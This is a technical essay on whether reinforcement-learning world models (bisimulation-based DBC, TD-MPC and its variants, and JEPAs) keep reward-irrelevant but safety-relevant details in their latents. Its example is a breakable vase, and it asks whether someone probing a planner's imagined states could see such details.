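The last column matters most for someone inspecting a plan, because it covers the robot's arrival in cell 2, just after the vase has broken. Blocking shards make the vase highly relevant beforehand, but they can't affect the robot's reward once it has passed them, so the metric merges the broken-vase and intact-vase states again. The same happens with a one-time penalty for breaking the vase, because it doesn't affect any later reward. Of the four corridors, only the one with a continuing penalty keeps the two states distinct in the latent for cell 2, where a person would look for the broken vase.

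The metric also limits how much reward can be lost by merging states. If c is at least as large as the discount γ, the best returns from two states differ by at most d / (1 − c). For a vase that lowers the reward by 0.01 per step, this limit is 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1, which is also the true difference in cell 2 when γ = 0.9. States at distance zero have the same best return, so merging them is attractive to anyone who cares only about the reward.

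### How DBC trains its encoder

Computing the bisimulation metric exactly requires comparing every pair of states under every action, which is impossible with camera images and continuous actions. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), by Zhang and colleagues, trains an encoder so that distances between latents approximate bisimulation distances. For each update, DBC draws a batch of recorded steps, each consisting of an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation, and pairs each one with a step from a shuffled copy of the batch.

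For a pair of steps i and j, the encoder loss is

( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂(P̂(· | zᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(· | zⱼ, aⱼ)) )².

The term ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ is the distance between the two latents, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. The loss is zero when this distance equals the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next latents. Gradients flow only through the distance on the left, so the encoder can't lower the loss by altering the predictions.

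The dynamics model P̂ predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next latent, with mean μ and covariance Σ. Training reduces the squared error between the predicted next latent and the encoding of the real next observation. To compare the predictions for states i and j, DBC uses W₂ instead of W₁ because W₂ has a simple formula for Gaussians: W₂² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Σᵢ^½ − Σⱼ^½‖².

Suppose the robot is in cell 2, and an untrained encoder places the states with the vase intact and broken 0.5 apart along one coordinate. Nothing changes from one step to the next, so an accurate dynamics model predicts next latents that are also 0.5 apart. Because the rewards are equal, the encoder loss sets the target distance to γ times that separation, which is 0.45 for γ = 0.9. Once the encoder has moved the latents to that distance, the target drops to 0.405, and so on towards zero, so the latents gradually lose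 the information about whether the vase is broken.

The dynamics loss and the loss of the critic, the network that estimates returns, also shape the encoder. Like TD-MPC's losses, they allow the encoder to leave the vase out of the latent but don't train it to do so.

The encoder loss also barely penalizes dropping an object that matters only slightly to the reward. If a broken vase lowers the reward by 0.01 per step, merging the intact and broken states produces a squared error of 0.01² = 0.0001. Merging cell 1 with cell 2, which are at distance 1, produces an error of 1. DBC weights rewards by 1 instead of 1 − c, which scales up both errors but leaves their ratio at 10,000 to 1. A probe could in principle detect a separation of 0.01, but an encoder with ordinary training error may never produce one reliably.

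DBC uses its dynamics model only to train the encoder, so it produces no imagined plans for a person to inspect. Zhang and colleagues suggest planning with the model as future work, and later researchers added a bisimulation loss to TD-MPC, which does plan.

### What the theorems guarantee

Zhang and colleagues connect the metric to causal graphs in two theorems. Theorem 3 states that the bisimulation classes correspond only to the causal ancestors of present and future reward. Theorem 4 states that if distances between latents equal bisimulation distances, the latents contain information about all these ancestors. The same latents should therefore work for any new reward whose causal ancestors are among those of the old one.

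The proof of Theorem 4 changes one variable at a time. Changing a variable that is not an ancestor of the reward leaves all rewards the same under every sequence of actions, so the bisimulation distance between the original and changed states is zero. The distance can be positive when the variable is an ancestor, because changing it can alter a present or future reward.

When the shards block the robot's path, the vase is an ancestor of the reward, but the distance between the intact and broken states is zero once the robot has reached cell 2. The theorem guarantees that the metric separates states wherever the variable still affects reward, but not that every latent records the variable.

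Zhang and colleagues remark alongside Theorem 4 that a representation learned for walking won't carry over to picking up objects. This implies that the representation would leave out objects such as vases on the floor, because a reward for walking doesn't depend on them, even though they are in plain view and the robot could kick them over. Zhang and colleagues present this as a limit on reusing the representation, but it also limits what an observer could learn about those objects from the latents.

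Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) warn in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* that removing information unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent hasn't met before.

### DBC with distractors and new rewards

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated robots that learn to walk, run or balance. They compared plain backgrounds with distracting ones that showed either coloured circles drifting like gas particles or natural videos. With plain backgrounds, SLAC, a method that reconstructs the image, generally did best. As the backgrounds became more complex, the other methods' scores fell while DBC's held up, and with natural video DBC did substantially better than the rest.

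The DBC paper also projects the latents onto a two-dimensional map and averages the images for ten neighbouring points. In the averaged image, the robot is sharp and the background is blurred, so the neighbouring latents came from images with similar robot poses but different backgrounds. This suggests that the background has little influence on the latents, although it doesn't rule out that a probe could still recover some background information from them.

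In another test, DBC trained with the drifting circles still performed well with natural videos it had never seen. New policies for standing and running also worked when trained on latents from a frozen encoder that had been trained on walking. Theorem 4 predicts this, because standing and running depend on much the same variables as walking. The paper doesn't test a task where the theorem predicts failure, such as picking up an object that the walking reward ignores.

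The robot's actions don't affect any of these distractors, so the tests provide little direct evidence about side effects. In theory, bisimulation treats an unbroken vase and a passing cloud alike, but a trained network might not, because the robot's actions can change the vase, which ties it more closely to the things the network has to track.

### Crashes in the driving test

The driving experiment comes closer to a consequence that people care about. Zhang and colleagues used CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, and gave the agent a 300-degree view from five cameras. The car had 1,000 time steps to get as far as possible along a highway with 20 other vehicles. At each step the reward was

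metres of progress − 0.0001 × collision impulse − |steering|,

with the impulse in newton-seconds. They compared DBC with four other methods. Two of them did poorly: one reconstructs the images, and the other uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the latents of related observations together and pushes the rest apart. The other two did better. DeepMDP trains its latents to predict the reward and the next latent, and soft actor-critic (SAC) learns to act directly from the images.

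| Average over 100 episodes | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven (m) | 123.2 | 106.7 | 179.0 |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Episodes that reached 100 m | 12% | 17% | 24% |

DBC's crash intensity was about 37% higher than DeepMDP's, perhaps partly because DBC drove much further. Per metre, its crash intensity was lower, at about 14.9 compared with 18.4 for DeepMDP.

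The two collision records barely differ in reward. If crash intensity is the total impulse of an episode, collisions reduce DBC's reward by about 0.27 points per episode and DeepMDP's by about 0.20. The difference of 0.07 points equals the reward for seven centimetres of progress. DBC drove 72 metres further, so it was clearly the better driver by the reward it was trained on.

Despite these results, DBC's latents may still encode collisions. A car that hits a barrier usually stops making progress, so obstacles affect the reward even without a collision penalty. The latents are more likely to lose how severe a crash was and what the car hit. If two crashes stop the car equally but their impulses differ by 1,000 newton-seconds, their rewards differ by only 0.1 points.

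Zhang and colleagues give an example of this merging in their map of the driving latents. In one region, the encoder detects an obstacle to the right of the car. The obstacle could be a dark wall, a bright car or a truck, but they note that the difference is irrelevant to the task and call these states behaviourally equivalent. That is correct for highway progress, but a person checking the plan would want to know whether the car was about to hit a wall or a vehicle with people in it.

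### When irrelevant details survive

DBC uses an on-policy version of the metric defined above, which replaces the maximum over actions with the actions that the current policy takes. This makes the computation feasible, but it also means that irrelevant details can affect the metric again.

Suppose the robot in the original corridor again leaves cell 0 only if the vase is intact, and always moves forward from the other cells. The on-policy distance between starting in cell 0 with an intact vase and with a broken one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, the same as when the shards block the corridor. The vase affects this metric only because the policy's action in cell 0 depends on it.

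*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) proves that an on-policy metric ignores noise if the policy does. It also shows that an optimal policy doesn't guarantee this. When two actions are equally good in the long run but give different immediate rewards, an optimal policy can choose between them based on the noise. The metric then separates two states that exact bisimulation would merge.

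DBC's use of recorded actions creates a further problem. If the robot moved forward in one recorded step with an intact vase and stayed put in another with a broken one, the predicted next latents are far apart because the actions differed. The loss still pushes the "intact" and "broken" latents apart, and the encoder can lower it by encoding whether the vase is intact.

Luo and colleagues measured how much noise survives. They compared five methods that learn a metric, including DBC, with SAC and DeepMDP, which don't. Their tests covered 20 tasks with observations given as lists of numbers and 14 with images, in 370 combinations of task and noise. For each encoder they calculated a denoising factor from two average distances between latents:

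- Pos, for observations with the same task-relevant state but different noise;
- Neg, for observations drawn independently of each other.

The denoising factor is (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos). A perfect encoder gives Pos = 0 and a factor of 1. If changing the noise moves the latent as far as switching to another random observation, the factor is 0. If it moves the latent a fifth as far, the factor is 0.8 / 1.2 ≈ 0.67.

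DBC did worst of the seven methods, while DeepMDP and SAC did surprisingly well. Among the metric methods, SimSR had the best returns and denoising when the inputs were lists of numbers, and RAP did best in most image tasks. But the metrics may have contributed little to these results. Much of SimSR's advantage came from its next-latent loss and from normalising its latents, and Luo and colleagues note that RAP's published settings almost switch off its metric learning.

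Normalisation also made a large difference to other methods. On a task in which a robot finger turns an object, normalising DeepMDP's latents raised its average return from 168 to 926, and it then performed about as well as SimSR.

To isolate the effect of the metrics, Luo and colleagues trained separate encoders on the metric loss alone, while a SAC agent collected the data. These encoders filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict the next latent. Adding a metric loss to the next-latent loss generally did not help.

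These tests show that a loss with the right target in theory can be weak in practice. They are only limited evidence against the idea that bisimulation is the objective most likely to delete the vase, because the noise in them was random and fresh at every step. No model can predict such noise, so a next-latent loss also penalizes keeping it. A vase is highly predictable, since it stays as it is until the robot breaks it, so a model can keep it without increasing that loss.

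The study's definition of noise also excludes anything the agent can affect, so its tests do not cover a breakable vase. The proof that exact bisimulation merges noisy states still applies to the vase, because it only requires that the vase never influences position or reward. It is not yet known how thoroughly a trained metric encoder deletes such an object.

The results also cast some doubt on the distractor experiments that DBC became known for. Luo and colleagues found that greyscale natural video, the usual test in earlier work, was hardly more difficult than a plain background for SAC and DeepMDP. Random noise in each background pixel was the hardest of the image settings.

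### When everything collapses

Bisimulation can also discard too much information. Ferns and colleagues give an example with four states and one action, in which only one state carries a reward. If we set that reward to zero, all four states become equivalent, no matter how differently they behave. More generally, whenever the reward is constant, the largest bisimulation puts every state in one class.

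Few real tasks have a constant reward, but an agent may see one early in training. Suppose the robot always starts in cell 0 or 1 and hasn't learned to move. Every reward it receives is zero, so the on-policy distance between any two states it visits is zero, even if they are in different cells. Under the original metric, the distance between cells 0 and 1 is 0.9, because that metric includes what would happen if the robot moved forward.

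Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong put a limit on all on-policy distances. Let c_R and c_T be the weights on the reward term and the next-state term, Δ the largest difference in expected reward under the policy, and D the largest distance between any two states. No distance can exceed c_R Δ + c_T D, and this applies to D itself, so

D ≤ c_R Δ / (1 − c_T).

If Δ is zero, D is zero and the metric gives the encoder no reason to distinguish any states at all.

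They also prove that when transitions are deterministic, the average distance between states is exactly c_R / (1 − c_T) times the average difference in reward. For example, with c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.99, distances can be as large as 100 if rewards range from 0 to 1. But if the agent earns a reward of 1 on only one step in a thousand, two randomly chosen steps differ in reward by about 0.002 on average, so the average distance is only 0.2. An encoder trained to match these distances has little room to represent the robot's own position, let alone the vase.

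Latents can also fail in the opposite way, by growing without limit. If the learned dynamics keep predicting next latents that are further apart than the current ones, the targets in DBC's loss keep growing. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong saw this in a version of CartPole that gave reward only within 1% of the usual range of pole angles. DBC's latents exploded and training diverged, while SAC solved the task.

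They proposed three repairs, which differ in what they do for the vase.

The method forces all latents into a ball whose diameter is the maximum distance the theory allows. This prevents the latents from growing without bound but adds no information.

The agent receives extra reward when its dynamics model predicts the next latent badly, so rewards vary even when there is no task reward. But this error is measured between latents, so if the encoder has already discarded information about the vase, breaking it adds no error and earns no extra reward.

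**Inverse dynamics** adds a network that predicts the agent's action from two successive latents. This preserves information about what the agent controls, but it can still lose information about a vase that the robot can break. In the corridor, the change in position shows whether the robot moved forward, so the vase isn't needed to identify the action. This repair would preserve information about the vase only if the vase's condition revealed something about the action that the robot's movement didn't.

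Limiting the latents and adding a surprise reward together improved performance. When random numbers were added to the observations in the CartPole task, SAC failed too, but the combination still succeeded. On Mountain Car, where reward is rare, every method without a surprise reward stayed close to zero. DBC with a surprise reward was unstable until its latents were also limited.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) replaces the difference between two observed rewards with the expected difference between two reward predictions, each drawn from a Gaussian. It sets a minimum for the spread of these predictions, so the expected difference stays above zero even where every true reward is zero. It reports better exploration than recent methods on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and on a set of mazes.

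This repair weakens the link between distance and reward. In a region without reward, two independent predictions with variance Σ differ on average by 2√(Σ/π), whatever distinguishes the two states. Two states that differ only in the vase therefore get a positive target distance, much like two that differ in position, and an encoder could meet that target by recording the vase. Liang and colleagues intend their metric to filter out irrelevant details, but without rewards, the term that prevents collapse also means the encoder is no longer trained to merge the intact and broken states completely.

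## What does TD-MPC keep besides what predicts reward and value?

TD-MPC's training losses require the latent to hold whatever predicts reward and value, but they don't require it to leave out everything else. It has no loss like DBC's, which pulls together the latents of states that differ only in the vase. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022) nevertheless write in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* that their model learns "to only model elements of the environment that are predictive of reward". How much else the latent keeps matters in practice because TD-MPC's successor, TD-MPC2, is among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

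### The loss and the planner

TD-MPC has the same five parts as TD-MPC2: an encoder h, latent dynamics d, a reward head R, a value head Q and a policy p. Each training update takes a short recorded sequence and encodes only its first observation. The dynamics then predict all the later latents from the recorded actions. At every step the loss is

c₁ (R(z, a) − r)² + c₂ (Q(z, a) − y)² + c₃ ‖d(z, a) − h⁻(s′)‖².

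The first term compares the predicted reward with the recorded one. The second trains the value head towards y = r + γQ⁻(z′, p(z′)), the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next latent. The third, the latent consistency loss, compares the predicted next latent with the encoding of the actual next observation.

The networks h⁻ and Q⁻ are slow-moving averages of h and Q. Training treats their outputs as constants (a stop-gradient), so it changes only the prediction to fit the target. The reward and value terms keep the encoder from giving every observation the same latent.

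Gradients from all three terms flow back through the predicted steps to the encoder. A factor of λᵗ gives later steps less weight. Shimizu and Tomizuka (2024), in *Bisimulation Metric for Model Predictive Control*, ran TD-MPC with λ = 0.5, c₁ = c₃ = 0.5 and c₂ = 0.1. With that λ, a prediction five steps after the first gets 1/32 of its weight.

TD-MPC2 keeps this design with several changes. It computes the consistency target with the current encoder instead of a slow-moving copy, still behind a stop-gradient. The reward and value heads use classification over numerical bins on a logarithmic scale, which helps when rewards differ greatly in size between tasks. TD-MPC2 has five value heads, and the value target uses the lower estimate from two picked at random.

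TD-MPC2 also normalises the latent by dividing its coordinates into groups and applying a softmax to each, so the values in a group are positive and add up to 1. With a temperature of 1, the raw pair (1, 0) becomes (0.73, 0.27). Hansen and colleagues found this normalisation essential for stable training. It stops latents from exploding, but it doesn't select features by their relevance to reward, since a group can encode a vase as easily as a position.

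The original TD-MPC plans five steps ahead, which limits what a person could inspect. In each round, the planner samples 512 action sequences, adds some proposed by the policy, and refits its sampling distribution to the best 64. It usually runs six rounds. The value head summarises everything after the fifth step in one number. If the vase would break on the eighth step, no imagined latent in the plan would cover that moment, however much the latents record. An inspector would have to run the dynamics further than the planner does.

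### Three kinds of irrelevant object

The effect of the consistency loss on a reward-irrelevant object depends on how well the dynamics can predict that object. A small calculation on a toy model shows this, though it is not an experimental result.

Suppose one coordinate of the latent records only a spare object, which has two conditions, y = 1 and y = −1, equally common in the data. The encoder sets the coordinate to wy, and the dynamics multiply it by m to predict its next value. Let ρ be the correlation between y at one step and y at the next. The consistency loss is then

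E[(mwy − w̄y′)²] = m²w² − 2ρmww̄ + w̄².

Here w̄ has the same value as w, but the stop-gradient treats it as a constant. The gradient is 2mw(m − ρ) for the encoder's weight w and 2w²(m − ρ) for the dynamics' weight m. Both are zero when m = ρ, which gives the best available prediction. If training takes small steps, w² and m² change by the same amount, so w² − m² stays fixed. Training that starts from w = 1 and m = 0.5 therefore ends with w² = 0.75 + ρ².

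| Spare object | ρ | Encoder weight w after training | Consistency loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase that nobody touches | 1 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Metronome arm that changes sides every step | −1 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Cat that usually stays where it was | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.30 |
| Light that flickers at random | 0 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The vase and the metronome add nothing to the loss once the dynamics have learned to predict them, so the latent can keep both. In this example, training even strengthens their representation. To predict the metronome's smooth swing, the latent must record its direction as well as its position. When TD-MPC works from images, it receives three successive frames, which show the direction.

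The loss penalises the flickering light, because a latent without it would have a lower loss, but the stop-gradient blocks most of the gradient that would remove it. The encoder's weight on the light falls only from 1 to 0.87. By then the dynamics have learned to ignore the coordinate, so the encoder gets no further gradient from it. Without a stop-gradient, the encoder's gradient at m = ρ would be 2w(1 − ρ²), which would keep shrinking the weight until the light was gone from the latent.

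If the encoder's weight starts at 0.3 instead of 1, the random light disappears completely. The outcome also changes when one coordinate mixes two features and m stays at its best value. The sum of their squared weights is then constant, and weight moves from the less predictable feature to the more predictable one. A still object could therefore displace noise in a crowded latent.

The reward and value heads probably don't remove the object either. Suppose the encoder stores the vase in one latent coordinate with weight w, and the reward head starts with a small weight u on that coordinate, although the vase has no effect on reward. The resulting error is u²w². Training reduces this error but keeps w² − u² fixed. If w starts at 1 and u at 0.1, u falls to zero while w falls only to 0.995, so the encoder keeps nearly all of its weight on the vase.

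An untrained encoder already preserves much of the information in an image, since its random weights mix the pixels without selecting among them. If the toy model's calculation carries over to real networks, a trained TD-MPC will keep some of these accidental features because nothing removes them. The result could differ in real training, where the optimiser adjusts the step size for each weight, the latent has limited capacity, and TD-MPC2's normalisation prevents weights from growing freely.

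The vase in the corridor is one of the predictable objects, because the robot's position and action are enough to predict when it breaks. However, a dynamics network that copied the vase coordinate forward at every step would be wrong only once per run. If the vase's two conditions are coded as 1 and −1 and a run lasts 100 steps, that error adds 4/100 = 0.04 to the average squared error. The loss therefore penalizes the model only slightly for missing the break, which is the step a person most wants to see. MuZero's loss has no consistency term, so it doesn't penalize this error at all.

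### Probes of trained TD-MPC models

Two studies from 2026 have probed TD-MPC latents. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained TD-MPC in one room of a four-room grid world. The agent could turn left, turn right or step forward, and earned more the closer it was to a goal. They compared three kinds of observation:

- global position and direction (four numbers);
- direction and the distances to the nearest obstacles (six numbers);
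- all of these together (eight numbers).

For each kind they trained six models, with different random seeds, for 100,000 steps. They then froze the models and fitted linear probes. They trained one probe to identify the room, using latents from all four rooms, so chance accuracy was 25%. They trained two others to predict the agent's direction and its position within the room, using latents from the training room alone. Mesbah and Wu first tested these two on held-out states from that room, then applied them unchanged to the other rooms.

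The direction and position probes did not always transfer. The largest failures came when the observations used global position and the room had moved. In some tests, Mesbah and Wu shifted the room by 26 or 39 cells but kept its layout and rules the same, so nothing relevant to the agent's movements changed. They also compared the latents of matching states in different rooms and found that the shift could make them less alike.

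This study provides more evidence about the reliability of probes than about what the reward removes. Position and direction affect how quickly the agent can reach the goal, so its reward depends on them. The room's identity was constant throughout training, so there was no variation in it for the losses to keep or drop. For the vase, the lesson is that a probe fitted on ordinary situations can misread unfamiliar ones, even though the same property is still in the observation.

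Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied imagined latents in *Recovered or Memorized?*. They trained 35 TD-MPC2 models to swing up a pendulum, with five random seeds for each of seven settings. They gave the models a 32-number observation, which a fixed random network produced from the pendulum's three-number state. They fitted a linear map with a constant offset from latents back to these observations, then ran the models forward by 5, 10 and 25 steps and compared the decoded paths with a simulator's.

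A score of 1 means a perfectly predicted path, and 0 means an error as large as that from predicting no movement. With standard settings, the average score was 0.60 at 5 steps, 0.58 at 10 and −0.01 at 25. At 10 steps, six of the seven settings clearly beat a method that looked up the most similar recorded state and replayed what followed. At 25 steps, none reliably beat predicting no movement. Latents with 128 coordinates scored higher than those with 1,024 at 5 and 10 steps, so a larger latent did not make the pendulum easier to read.

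They also altered part of the starting latent and checked whether the predicted path changed as it would in the simulator. A model that didn't respond at all would have a relative error of 1. The standard models averaged 1.00 at 5 steps, 1.61 at 10 and 2.09 at 25. So a linear readout can look reasonable for a while even when the model responds incorrectly to a change. Francisco and colleagues point out that the models may encode the dynamics in a nonlinear way that their linear map misses. They also fitted the map on unusually fast states outside the training data, which may have lowered the scores.

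The pendulum's angle and speed determine its reward, so every model's objective favored keeping them. Yet the readout failed 25 steps ahead. A probe's failure to find a vase that far ahead would therefore be weak evidence that the objective had discarded the vase.

Both studies used low-dimensional state inputs, not camera images, and neither environment contained an extra object. No published study appears to have probed an image-trained TD-MPC or TD-MPC2 for information about an object that doesn't affect the reward. The TD-MPC2 paper tested image inputs on ten tasks but measured returns, not the contents of the latents.

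### Evidence from related image models

Results from other image-trained models are mixed. *MotionJEPA* (2026) examined LeWorldModel, the reward-free JEPA. A decoder fitted afterwards to its frozen latents often reconstructed the unchanging parts of the scene but recovered the moving, task-relevant parts only weakly. This fits the calculation for still objects. But LeWorldModel, unlike TD-MPC, has no reward or value loss to strengthen the task features, so a still background may be less dominant in TD-MPC.

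In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) ran the closest test for objects that move at random. They trained a next-latent predictor on images of a dot that the agent moves and a second dot that moves at random. They also trained a network to recover the action from two successive latents. Nearly all the variation in the latents lay in two directions, which matched the two coordinates of the controlled dot. The random dot was largely absent from the latents, although a probe might still find a faint trace of it in the remaining directions.

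That result may not carry over to TD-MPC. The loss that Ivashkov and colleagues write down has no stop-gradient, so it directly pushes the encoder to drop unpredictable features. TD-MPC's stop-gradient removes this pressure.

*Task-Induced Representation Learning* (2022) gives the best reason to doubt that irrelevant features remain in the latents. It trained image encoders on task objectives, then trained a network to identify which background video was playing. The network could not do so confidently from the task-trained latents, but it classified the videos perfectly from the latents of unsupervised methods. Task losses can evidently filter out a background better than the toy model suggests. But these encoders weren't TD-MPC's, and a video that fills the background may interfere with the task much more than a single vase does, so an encoder may benefit less from removing the vase.

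### Adding a bisimulation loss

Shimizu and Tomizuka's method, BS-MPC, adds DBC's kind of pressure to TD-MPC. It keeps the three losses and adds a fourth, which compares the observation with another from a shuffled copy of the batch:

c₄ ( ‖z − ż‖₁ − |r − ṙ| − γ‖z′ − ż′‖₂² )².

The dots mark the second observation, and the next latents z′ and ż′ are predictions from a slow-moving copy of the dynamics.

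DBC uses the distance between next latents, but BS-MPC's formula squares it, which would merge the intact and broken states much faster. If they again start 0.5 apart in cell 2, with γ = 0.99, DBC's first target is 0.495, whereas BS-MPC's is 0.99 × 0.5² ≈ 0.25. The next BS-MPC target is about 0.06. For states more than about 1.01 apart, BS-MPC's target is larger than the current distance, so the formula would push them further apart.

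Shimizu and Tomizuka tested BS-MPC and TD-MPC on five image-based control tasks with driving videos in the background. BS-MPC earned higher returns on all five. They argue that TD-MPC's encoder only has to keep the latent dynamics consistent, so it struggles to filter out the video. Their argument contradicts the original claim that TD-MPC models only what predicts reward. The returns don't show which is right, because the video could have lowered TD-MPC's returns either by entering the latent and disturbing the predictions or by making it harder for the encoder to find the robot.

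It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the bisimulation loss. Shimizu and Tomizuka chose its weight c₄ separately for each environment: 0.5 for Cartpole, the same as the weight of the consistency loss, but 0.001 for the walking robot and 10⁻⁸ for the robot dog. BS-MPC still did much better than TD-MPC on the dog tasks, where the bisimulation loss should have had almost no influence.

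A second change may explain this. BS-MPC encodes every observation in the sequence and predicts one step from each, instead of encoding only the first and predicting the rest. This may make training more stable than TD-MPC's, which sometimes collapsed after a promising start. Luo and colleagues also found that adding a metric loss to a next-latent loss generally didn't help, which is another reason for caution.

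BS-MPC may be worse than TD-MPC for inspecting plans. Its fourth loss penalises keeping the vase in the latent, at least where c₄ is large enough to matter. It also trains the dynamics only one step at a time, so nothing directly corrects the errors that build up over a plan of several steps. Shimizu and Tomizuka didn't probe either method's latents, so both concerns are inferences from the objective.

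### Many rewards in one model

A designer could also try to preserve more information by training one model on many rewards. Hansen and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 models on 80 tasks at once, using 545 million recorded steps from 240 single-task agents. The tasks covered several robot bodies and many goals, such as opening and closing doors. The average score rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million.

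If one encoder produced the same latent whatever the task, the latent would have to hold every variable that any of the rewards depends on. Suppose the corridor robot has two tasks, reaching cell 2 and keeping the vase intact. A shared latent would need the robot's position for the first and the vase's condition for the second. A probe could then recover the vase's condition even while the robot was only trying to reach cell 2.

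Multitask TD-MPC2 doesn't give this guarantee, because its encoder, like its other four parts, also receives a learned embedding e of the current task. The latent is z = h(s, e), so the encoder may record the vase when e stands for the vase task and drop it when e stands for the corridor task. Because the tasks share weights, keeping the vase in both is probably easier than removing it in one, but nobody seems to have tested this.

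While the robot plans with the corridor embedding, an inspector could also encode the same observation with the vase embedding and run the planned actions through the dynamics with that embedding. The vase task requires the resulting latents to hold the vase's condition. This would work only if someone had thought to include such a task and its training data included similar situations.

Further results suggest that multitask models learn some shared structure beyond individual rewards. The learned embeddings group tasks more by robot body and objects than by goal. Hansen and colleagues also trained a model on 70 tasks and then continued training it on each of 10 new ones. After 20,000 steps on a new task, it scored about twice as high as a model trained from scratch. They updated the whole model during this second stage, so it could have learned any missing features. Probing the latents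 before the second stage would show whether training on the first 70 rewards had already preserved the information needed for the new tasks.

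## Which features survive when a model predicts only its own latents?

Training on many rewards can make a model keep more of a scene, but someone has to write each reward. A JEPA usually trains without any reward, so whether it keeps the robot or the vase doesn't depend on which one affects a reward.

### A loss that names no features

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, write the JEPA loss as

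E‖g(f(x)) − f(x′)‖² + λR(f(x)).

The encoder f turns the observation x into a latent, and the predictor g is trained to predict the latent of the next observation x′. In models built for control, the predictor also receives the action. The regulariser R, with weight λ, prevents collapse, in which every observation gets the same latent.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) compares the search for safeguards against collapse to Whac-A-Mole. Some methods whiten the latents, which gives every coordinate the same spread and removes correlations between them. Others push the latents of unrelated images apart, or compute the target with a second network behind a stop-gradient. *LeJEPA* argues that latents can satisfy some of these criteria and still be degenerate. Its own regulariser, SIGReg, projects the latents onto many random directions and penalises any projection that doesn't look Gaussian.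 LeWorldModel also uses SIGReg.

A regulariser of this kind controls how the latents are spread out, but not which features they encode. The encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, so it can lower the loss by changing the target. If the corridor's wallpaper differs between runs but stays the same within each run, a latent that encodes the wallpaper can be just as varied and predictable as one that encodes the robot.

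JEPAs are designed to discard unpredictable detail. In *VJEPA*, Huang (2026) says the aim is to capture predictable, task-relevant structure without the nuisance variation that a reconstructing model has to reproduce. In a toy experiment with a "noisy TV", Huang's models filtered out strong noise that made the representations of reconstructing models collapse. This helps when the unpredictable part of the scene is useless, but a feature's predictability doesn't always match its relevance to the task.

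### Slow features

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, trained JEPAs on videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. They gave the predictor the dot's movement at each step. In some videos the noise changed every frame, while in others it stayed fixed throughout and differed only between videos. They then fitted a linear probe for the dot's position.

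The JEPAs located the dot well when the noise kept changing but failed when the noise stayed fixed. A model trained to reconstruct the image handled both kinds of noise unless it was very bright. Adding a single stationary dot instead of noise also hurt the JEPAs.

Sobal and colleagues show that a JEPA can reach zero loss without encoding the moving dot. The encoder copies some of the fixed background noise into the latent, and the predictor outputs its input unchanged. The prediction is exact because the noise never changes during a video. Each video has its own random noise, so the latents are also well spread and their coordinates uncorrelated, as the regulariser requires. The paper suggests that a JEPA trained on dashcam footage might similarly learn cloud patterns instead of the behaviour of other road users.

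On this account, the latents will probably retain information about a vase that stands still for most of a run. A related theoretical analysis by Littwin and colleagues in 2024 suggests that a JEPA favours features that are predictable from their own past. Levy and colleagues point out that this analysis assumes a linear encoder and predictor, and features that evolve independently.

A larger latent might have room for the slow features and everything else. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that a JEPA keeps everything in one kind of world. The world has N independent Gaussian variables, each with the same correlation ρ between one step and the next, and the latent has exactly N coordinates. The best latent is then a rotation of the true variables, so a linear probe can recover all of them. The proof works because a suitably chosen polynomial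 of degree d in one variable has a step-to-step correlation of only ρᵈ, so recording the variable itself is always better than recording a nonlinear function of it.

That argument depends on every variable changing at the same rate. Suppose instead that a game's score has a step-to-step correlation of 0.99 and the ball's position has one of 0.9. The tenth-degree polynomial of the score then has a correlation of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, which is still higher than the ball's. The polynomials of degree 1 to 10 are uncorrelated with each other, so a latent with ten whitened coordinates would be most predictable if it recorded ten functions of the score and nothing about the ball. SIGReg should resist this better than whitening does, because several functions of one variable don't look jointly Gaussian. But the calculation shows how one slow feature could take up much more of a latent than is necessary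 to record it.

### Judging features as a set

A traffic light may change at random, so accounts that judge each feature by its own future predict that a JEPA will drop it. But the light's colour helps to predict whether a cyclist will stop. Levy and colleagues therefore argue that a JEPA selects a whole set of features at once. They call the selected set the predictive closure:

S∗ = the feasible set S with the greatest I( Y(S); Y′(S) ).

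Y(S) denotes the present values of the features in S, and Y′(S) their next values. The mutual information I measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A set is feasible if its entropy, the amount of information needed to specify its values, equals the entropy that the regulariser imposes on the latent.

The mutual information between successive latents equals the entropy of the next latent minus the uncertainty that remains once the current latent is known. The regulariser fixes the entropy, so training can raise the mutual information only by reducing the remaining uncertainty. If prediction errors are Gaussian with equal variance in every coordinate, that uncertainty falls exactly when the squared error does. This result assumes an ideally trained encoder whose latents match the target distribution, which real training only approximates.

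Maximising the mutual information is the same as minimising the sum

H( Y′(S) | x ) + I( x; Y′(S) | Y(S) ).

The first term, aleatoric uncertainty, is how uncertain the set's next values remain even when we know the whole current image. Recording a random light increases it. The second, predictive leakage, is how much better we could predict those values from the whole image than from the set alone. It increases when the set includes the cyclist but not the light.

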